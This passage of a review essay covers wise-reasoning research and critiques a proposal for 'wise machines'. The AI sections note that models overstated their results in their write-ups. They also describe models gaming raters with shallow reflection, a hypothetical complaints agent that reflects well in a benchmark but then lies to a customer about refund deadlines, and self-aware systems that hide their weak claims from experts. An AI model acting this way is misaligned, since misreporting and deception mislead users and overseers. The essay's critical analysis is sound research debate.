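These failures weaken one explanation of how self-distancing works, but the studies did not test the technique itself. In that explanation, third-person language creates distance, distance produces abstract thinking, and abstract thinking makes people reason more wisely. Calderon and colleagues tested whether distance produces abstract thinking. Their social condition compared two strangers, and no participants used their own names to think about their own problems. Third-person language could still help in another way, such as by calming people or reminding them that someone else is involved.

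In *The Wise Mind Balances the Abstract and the Concrete* (2024), Grossmann, Peetz and colleagues asked people to reflect on social challenges and measured abstract and concrete thinking separately, instead of treating them as opposite ends of one scale. In their pilot studies, with 915 participants, wise reasoning correlated with both abstract (.23) and concrete thinking (.28). Their main studies, with 1,151 participants, confirmed that both were associated with wise reasoning, and people who switched between them scored higher on it. The evidence is correlational, and in one pilot study the researchers tried to change how people were thinking and failed.

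Xu and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that thinking about one's own conflict dampens positive feelings and makes it harder to see beyond oneself. Both differences appeared in their data, but the path through both accounted for only a small part of the gap in wise reasoning. They also measured wise reasoning first and the supposed causes afterwards, so the order of events is a guess.

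Cheng and colleagues' third study makes this explanation look less likely. They asked 321 Chinese adults to recall either something awe-inspiring or an ordinary day, expecting awe to draw attention away from the self. If it did, awe should have helped people most with their own conflicts. Instead, people who recalled awe scored higher than those who recalled an ordinary day on friends' conflicts (4.16 against 4.02) but slightly lower on their own (3.97 against 4.05), so Solomon's paradox appeared only after awe.

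### One quality or several?

The 2016 diary study *Wise reasoning in the face of everyday life challenges* gave researchers reason to doubt that people have a fairly steady amount of wisdom. Participants reflected on their daily difficulties, and the same person reasoned much more wisely on some days than on others, and more wisely about social difficulties than about other kinds. This variation makes a single wisdom score harder to interpret. On their wiser days, people had more positive emotions, took a broader view of the event and were more forgiving.

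*Wisdom Reconsidered* (Smith, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) challenged the usual way of scoring wisdom from within Grossmann's own group, with Grossmann as senior author. Over a year, 499 North American adults repeatedly described a recent bad experience and reported how much they had used each of the four main features of wise reasoning. Smith and colleagues then compared two explanations for why these features tend to go together.

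The traditional explanation is a latent trait, a single unobserved quality that causes all four scores, as one infection can cause a cough, a headache and a temperature. If each score correlates at .7 with this trait and nothing else connects the scores, every pair of scores will correlate at .49 (.7 × .7). If this explanation is right, practising humble remarks would not make anyone better at compromise, because it would change one score without changing the trait that causes all four.

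In a network model, the features of wise reasoning affect each other directly, with no hidden quality behind them. For example, a man whose brother has cancelled dinner for the third time might admit that he doesn't know why (humility), and so consider that something in his brother's life may have changed. That prompts him to ask for his brother's perspective, and he learns about the new night shifts. He can then suggest breakfast instead (compromise). If each step correlates with the next at .7, humility and compromise, at opposite ends of the chain, correlate at only .34 (.7 × .7 × .7). Real networks have more connections, but the example shows how data can favour one model over the other. The choice matters in practice because, in a network, teaching someone humility could improve the other features.

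The network model fitted Smith and colleagues' data better than models with latent traits did. People's use of the features also varied between situations and was less stable over time than their personality or well-being. However, a good fit doesn't prove that one feature causes another, and network models are often flexible enough to fit well. All the scores were self-reports. The sample also seems to have been used before. *None the wiser* (Dorfman, Moscovitch and colleagues, 2021) described a year-long study of adversity with the same number of participants, who reported on a bad experience every three months.

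If the network model is right, researchers can still average the four features, but the average doesn't measure a single underlying trait. It works like a cost-of-living index, which usefully combines rent and food prices although no hidden quantity drives both. A person who scores 5 for humility, 5 for change, 1 for perspective-taking and 1 for compromise has the same average as someone who scores 3 on everything. Under a latent trait model, most of that unevenness would be noise around one true level. In a network, it shows that the first person knows she might be wrong but hasn't wondered what anyone else thinks. The earlier correlations with age and well-being still hold for the index, though they don't show that older or happier people have more of a single thing called wisdom.

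Smith and colleagues also found that patterns between people differed from patterns within one person over time. For example, people who generally try to see the other side may find compromises more often than others do, but the same person may try hardest in the worst quarrels, when no compromise is available. So a study that compares different people only once can't show what happens when one person changes.

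In *Wisdom in time*, Grossmann, Smith and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed the literature and concluded that many claims about how wisdom develops, or what it leads to, rely on data from a single point in time. Grossmann's own early work on age and well-being has this weakness.

The year-long data offer some support for self-distancing. People who reported more self-distancing and more distress than usual at one point reported more of the wisdom features three months later. Social support showed no such pattern. But nobody assigned these people to self-distance, so something else about those months may explain the result.

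### Cooperation and self-interest

None of this settles whether people who reason wisely treat others better. In *Navigating the Unknown*, a review of the field, Grossmann and Weststrate link the mental processes involved in wisdom to cooperation and reduced polarization, but only under some conditions. A link with cooperation is partly built into the measure, because people score higher for looking for a compromise.

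A link between wise reasoning and cooperation also doesn't mean that self-distancing makes people generous. An instruction to think in the third person doesn't mention caring for others. A player who steps back while dividing ten dollars with a stranger she will never meet may notice that the stranger has as good a claim to the money as she does, or that she can keep it all without consequences. Even if self-distancing led most players to keep more, wise reasoning and cooperation could still be linked. Self-distancing may help people pursue whatever they already want, and what they want belongs to the moral half of the common wisdom model, which the scores leave out. To test whether self-distancing makes people more generous, researchers would have to randomly assign people to self-distance, score each feature of their reasoning separately, and then see how they divide the money.

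## The proposal for wise machines, 2024 to 2026

Grossmann is one of the people proposing to build wise reasoning into machines. The proposal makes it a practical question whether wise reasoning leads people to treat others better or only helps them get what they already want. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) traced the main shortcomings of AI systems to a lack of wisdom in a November preprint, *Imagining and building wise machines*. Samuel Johnson, a psychologist at Waterloo, and Grossmann led the group of eleven, which included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell and the behavioural scientist Nick Chater.

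Johnson and colleagues published a heavily revised version in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026. It is an opinion article and reports no new experiments. Its argument relies on an analogy with people and on other groups' tests of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

### What wisdom is for

Johnson and colleagues define wisdom by its function, which is to solve problems that are intractable, meaning that analytic techniques such as optimization can't solve them. Sometimes the goals make a problem intractable. Values can be incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured on a common scale. For example, a woman offered a better job abroad can't put a salary figure on being with her father in his last years. A choice can also be transformative, changing what the person wants, as having a child may do.

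In other cases nobody can assign sensible probabilities. A situation may be radically uncertain (nobody can list the possible outcomes), chaotic (tiny differences at the start lead to very different results), nonstationary (the underlying process keeps changing) or out of distribution (too far from a person's experience or a model's training data). Some problems are computationally explosive, meaning that a best answer exists but finding it would take more computing than anyone has.

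People rely on object-level strategies, which are methods that produce a candidate answer. Johnson and colleagues describe three kinds: rules of thumb, causal stories about how things will unfold, and formal calculations. But there are many such strategies, and they conflict, as "look before you leap" conflicts with "he who hesitates is lost".

In the article, metacognition, or managing one's own thinking, involves seeking the inputs that a strategy needs, choosing a strategy when several conflict, and checking whether the outcome makes sense. One of the article's characters, Willa, has children who are quarrelling about money. Her rule is to put family relationships first, so she advises a compromise, but she would question that advice if she found that one child was exploiting the other.

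The skills that do these jobs make up perspectival metacognition, the first half of the common wisdom model. Johnson and colleagues list six of these skills, and the last column of the table matches them to the components Grossmann had been scoring in people.

| Skill | Meaning | Nearest earlier component |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Awareness of what one does and doesn't know | Intellectual humility |
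| Scenario flexibility | Considering the different ways a situation could unfold | Recognition of uncertainty and change |
| Context adaptability | Spotting what makes a situation like or unlike others | None |
| Epistemic deference | Willingness to defer to others' expertise | None |
| Perspective seeking | Drawing on several perspectives | Perspective-taking |
| Viewpoint balancing | Recognizing and integrating conflicting interests | Search for compromise |

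Their fullest example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist whose patient has symptoms she can't explain. Her rules "trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts" conflict. She recognizes that her usual strategies have failed (intellectual humility), asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better (perspective seeking), considers whether this patient is so unusual that the colleague's expertise doesn't apply (context adaptability), and adopts his view (epistemic deference).

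The example shows how the skills fit together, but the story simply assumes the colleague is right. A worse doctor could go through the same four steps and defer to someone who was mistaken. The case is also mostly about medical facts, so it doesn't show how the skills would settle a clash of values. *Summary: Imagining and building wise machines*, a long post on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, called "intractable" a strong word for a doctor putting her ego aside. Grossmann replied that the group had debated the term for a while because disciplines favoured different jargon, and that the examples were mainly meant to show the benefits of metacognition.

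### Four promised benefits

Johnson and colleagues expect wiser AI to be more robust, explainable, cooperative and safe.

A robust system, in their sense, is reliable, unbiased and flexible. A wise one would notice when it treated comparable cases differently and consider whether it had a good reason. It would look for gaps in its training data, perhaps request more, and lower its confidence in unfamiliar situations. This assumes that the system can tell which cases are comparable, what data is missing and when a situation is unfamiliar, which is most of the difficulty. For example, a hiring model trained on a company's past decisions has no data on people who never applied.

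The argument about explainability depends on whether people can observe their own reasoning, which psychologists have not settled. If they can, a machine with a similar design could report what led to its decision. But Chater has argued that the mind is "flat", with no hidden reasons for introspection to uncover. If he is right, people infer their reasons afterwards from what they did, and often get them wrong. A machine could then offer at most a reconstruction of its reasons, which would still be useful because an explanation, once given, constrains what the speaker does next. Johnson and colleagues leave the question open. They also cite research suggesting that current models make up explanations that don't match their underlying reasoning, so the improvement in explainability could be large or only superficial.

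Cooperation requires understanding the other party, exchanging information that both can trust, and making credible promises. People can make credible promises because breaking them would damage their reputations and bring feelings such as shame and guilt. A machine may not share these feelings with its human partner, and it may overestimate how much of its argument the partner can follow. Metacognition could help the machine check such assumptions, but it wouldn't give the partner a reason to believe the machine's promises.

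The safety argument is most convincing for everyday failures, such as incompetent tax advice or a biased parole algorithm. A system with accurate confidence can flag the cases it is likely to get wrong and leave them to a person, but doing so doesn't take much wisdom. Johnson and colleagues distinguish perspectival metacognition from ordinary metacognition, such as checking one's reasoning on tasks with clear right answers, and ordinary metacognition would prevent many of these failures.

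### A replacement for alignment?

The article's glossary defines AI alignment as ensuring that AI systems pursue the goals their human users intend. In 2024 Johnson and colleagues offered wise AI as "an alternative to aligning AI with specific human values", and wrote that alignment "may not be a feasible or even desirable engineering goal". The journal version is milder. It omits the sentence calling alignment possibly undesirable, and says that engineers may need to make AI wise in its dealings with others, "in addition to or perhaps instead of alignment", to achieve what alignment is meant to deliver. The publicity is milder still. According to Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom*, wiser systems could act more safely "by aligning more closely with human values".

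Johnson and colleagues object to alignment mostly over whose values to choose. People disagree about what AI should do, for example about whether a chatbot should give accurate information that reinforces a harmful stereotype. Philosophers disagree about whether to raise average well-being or total well-being, or to care for the whole biosphere. Today's values may also be wrong, in which case building them into machines could stall moral progress. Johnson and colleagues would rather align AI with the right strategies, and rely on institutions such as governments and markets to let values evolve.

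These are good reasons not to build one moral theory into every machine. They are weaker reasons to reject alignment as the glossary defines it, because a system that books the train its user asked for doesn't have to choose between average and total well-being. One commenter on the LessWrong summary proposes this kind of alignment, with an AI whose central goal is to follow instructions. The commenter admits that such a system would eventually fall into the wrong hands, and the 2024 preprint makes a similar point about users who are criminals or terrorists. Even an AI designed to follow instructions therefore has to depend on somebody's values.

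Metacognitive strategies can depend on values too. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a bias toward inaction, under which a system doesn't act if the action risks harm according to one of several conflicting human norms. Suppose the system manages blood transfusions. Some patients' religion forbids them, but by most medical norms, withholding blood from a dying patient is a grave harm. To apply the rule, someone must first decide whose norms apply to which patient and whether doing nothing can count as harm. Johnson and colleagues also want a wise system to learn about all the perspectives, but this would reveal the disagreement without resolving it. In the LessWrong summary, the writer allows that people may agree more about metacognitive strategies than about values, but still expects enough disagreement to cause trouble.

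The same commenter is more critical of the reliance on human institutions, which the commenter considers a sensible way to constrain weak AI systems but "a fool's errand" for superhuman ones.

### Training and architecture

Johnson and colleagues start from the premise that people learn object-level strategies from experience, whereas evolution built metacognition into the brain. They acknowledge that culture and self-reflection also shape metacognition, which Grossmann's own diary experiments tried to train. If the premise is roughly right, more experience alone won't make a model wise. Typical training also rewards a model's outputs rather than its reasoning, so the model may learn to copy a wise person's decisions without being wise.

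They suggest two ways round this. Imagine someone who pastes half of a lease into a chatbot and asks whether to sign.

In the first scheme, engineers train the model in two steps. The model first learns to recognize that the request calls for intellectual humility, and then learns to respond by asking for the missing pages. In the second scheme, the model states its strategy and gives its reply together, and earns a reward only if both are right. It gets no reward if it names intellectual humility but gives a confident verdict on the lease, or if it asks for the pages but names its strategy as "trust your judgment". In either scheme, engineers could judge the model against what a wise human would do, or by how acceptable its explanation is.

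The second scheme prevents some ways of being right by accident. But the stated strategy is also an output, so a model could learn to state the right strategy and give the right reply without the stated strategy influencing the reply. Johnson and colleagues describe this mismatch between explanation and reasoning elsewhere in the article. To rule it out, engineers would need to do something like change the stated strategy and see whether the reply changes.

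Training may not be enough, in their view, because language models produce text one small piece at a time, from what came before, without explicitly planning ahead. They therefore list changes to the design of the systems:

- **Checkpoints.** The system pauses when its confidence falls below a set threshold, then tries again or seeks outside verification. This works only if the confidence is accurate, since a model that is confidently wrong never pauses.
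- **Source ratings.** The system attaches a reliability score to each source and lowers it when the source leads to errors or contradictions. If it treats a source as having been right 8 times out of 10, five errors in a row would cut the score from 0.80 to 0.53 (8 out of 15). That suits train timetables better than moral disputes, where nobody can count the errors, and a lone source that is right could lose points for contradicting the rest.
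- **Debate.** Independently trained systems cross-examine an answer before the user sees it. They may still share a mistake if they learned from similar data.

The University of Waterloo, in *How to make wise AI systems* (2026), calls the research the first to suggest realistic ways of integrating wisdom into AI. Johnson and colleagues themselves call the ideas on this list "more speculative" than existing work.

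### Are the weaknesses still there?

The article describes AI as of 2025, and much of its evidence is older. Johnson and colleagues write that models invent answers instead of admitting ignorance, and misjudge their goals, their capabilities and the strength of their evidence. They also write that models have some metacognition, such as sorting mathematics problems by solution method, and can plan a little, as when a model prepares a rhyme.

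By late 2026 the part about planning looks dated. Leading models plan well enough, by whatever mechanism, to complete software tasks as agents that would take a skilled person a day or more, and to prove theorems that had been open for decades. This weakens the argument that the basic design is inadequate more than the main claim, because a proof can be tested for validity and perspectival metacognition is for problems without such a test.

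The criticism that AI models are overconfident has held up better. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported on two models that tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents faced with conflicting information, treats humility as separate from accuracy, as Johnson and colleagues do.

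### Scoring a machine's reflections

Johnson and colleagues would start testing machines for wisdom with the tasks that Grossmann uses on people. A model would read a social dilemma and reflect on what to do next, and raters would score the reflection on criteria fixed in advance. The dilemmas would have to be detailed because wisdom depends on context, and they would have to be new because the models' training data probably includes the published ones. Johnson and colleagues would add problems that an AI agent might itself face, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

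Other models could do the rating if their scores agreed with human raters' scores, and there is some evidence that they can. In *Shadows of wisdom*, Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024) had language models classify accounts of a workplace conflict from 347 Canadian and American adults by whether they showed intellectual humility, perspective-taking, open-mindedness and a search for compromise. The models agreed with expert human coders more than 80% of the time. The best models had a median Cohen's kappa of .80, on a measure that corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 did well when given a few scored examples, as did a smaller model that the researchers had adapted for the task, but both were somewhat worse at recognizing intellectual humility.

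That would save researchers a lot of reading in studies of people. But it doesn't show that models can rate the writing of other models, which may differ from people's writing in ways that affect the score.

The closest evidence on how models would do on wise reasoning tests comes from related tasks. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, gave an established test of social judgment to five chatbots and 276 people. Three of the chatbots (Claude, Copilot and you.com's assistant) were significantly better than the people at proposing suitable behaviour. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) compared AI and human answers to people seeking advice online about their well-being. Readers preferred the AI answers, even though they could more readily tell that an AI had written them. These results make it likely that a current model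 would do well on Grossmann's tasks, but a high score might not mean much.

The reason is how the scoring works. In the 2021 diary experiments, people almost never reached the top level, which requires developing two instances of a theme. A language model can do that for all five themes in a few seconds, especially if it has learned that raters like these themes. The LessWrong summary raises the worry that models will learn shallow metacognition just good enough to satisfy the raters. The human tasks also have no theme for epistemic deference or context adaptability, so they would miss a third of the skills on the article's list.

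The summary's writer also worried that wise people sometimes know what to do without being able to explain it, so scoring explanations would miss them. Grossmann replied that he had evidence from a wide range of countries that most cultures associate wise decisions mainly with deliberation. This is evidence of how people think wise decisions are made, but wise people may decide differently.

### From reflection to conduct

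A more serious problem is that a model may reflect well and then act badly. Suppose an AI agent handles complaints for a shop that wants to pay fewer refunds. Asked in a benchmark whether it would mislead a customer about her rights, the agent considers her side, the shop's side and what it doesn't know about the case. But when it handles a real complaint, it falsely tells the customer that the refund deadline has passed.

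Raters who saw only the reflection would give this agent a high score. Johnson and colleagues cite research on models' explanations that don't match their reasoning, so there is a real risk that an agent's words won't match its conduct. That research can't show how often this would happen.

Johnson and colleagues partly anticipate this. They call benchmarks a "crucial start", say nothing replaces real-world interaction, and conclude that AI should enter the real world slowly. A better benchmark would score what a model does during a task as well as what it writes when asked to reflect.

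### Would a wise machine be good?

Johnson and colleagues ask whether wiser machines might pursue undesirable goals, as smarter ones might, and answer "Perhaps not". In 2024 they had written that the answer was plausibly "no". Their evidence is that people with wise metacognition are more cooperative and more oriented toward the common good. They also suggest that self-interest might lead a wise agent to cooperate, since someone who deals repeatedly with the same partners, or whose reputation matters to others, often does best that way.

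Even among people, that evidence doesn't show that wise reasoning creates concern for others. The argument from self-interest is weaker for machines, because an AI system powerful enough to do without its partners would have little reason to care about its reputation with them. The LessWrong summary's writer rejects the inference altogether because of the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. The writer sees no reason why wisdom should be an exception, though training for wisdom might still improve a model's values somewhat. The commenter who favoured instruction-following also argues that wisdom helps an agent fulfil its values but doesn't define them. This commenter expects metacognitive checks to make AI agents considerably more capable, which is welcome only if their goals are good.

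Metacognition could even make a badly motivated system more dangerous. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* raises the possibility that accurate self-awareness makes it easier to deceive others. A system that can identify its shaky claims could avoid making them in front of an expert.

Johnson and colleagues give three replies to the worry that trying to build wise AI might fail or turn out badly. In one, they concede that trying would be riskier than halting all AI progress, but think it clearly better than the present course of increasing capabilities without wise metacognition. That comparison leaves out other options, such as spending the same effort on monitoring AI systems or limiting what they can do.

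Another reply is that AI "will not act autonomously" in the medium term, and that people will work with it as a tool that supports their wisdom instead of replacing it. This reply does not appear in the revision that Johnson and colleagues submitted in December 2025. It also seems inconsistent with the article's opening, where they write that AI systems increasingly act as agents in the world.

Finally, they expect the four benefits to reinforce one another. For instance, a system that explains itself is easier for people to correct, which makes it more robust. That is plausible if the explanations are true, but a fluent, false explanation could have the opposite effect by persuading people not to intervene.

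The LessWrong summary's writer would rather build wise advisers than wise agents, so that people can make up for the AI's weaknesses. Grossmann answered that he liked the idea and that nothing in the paper conflicted with it, since "it all depends on how humans will use the technology". One of the article's open questions is whether people with such an adviser would become wiser themselves or would leave reflection to the adviser and get worse at it.
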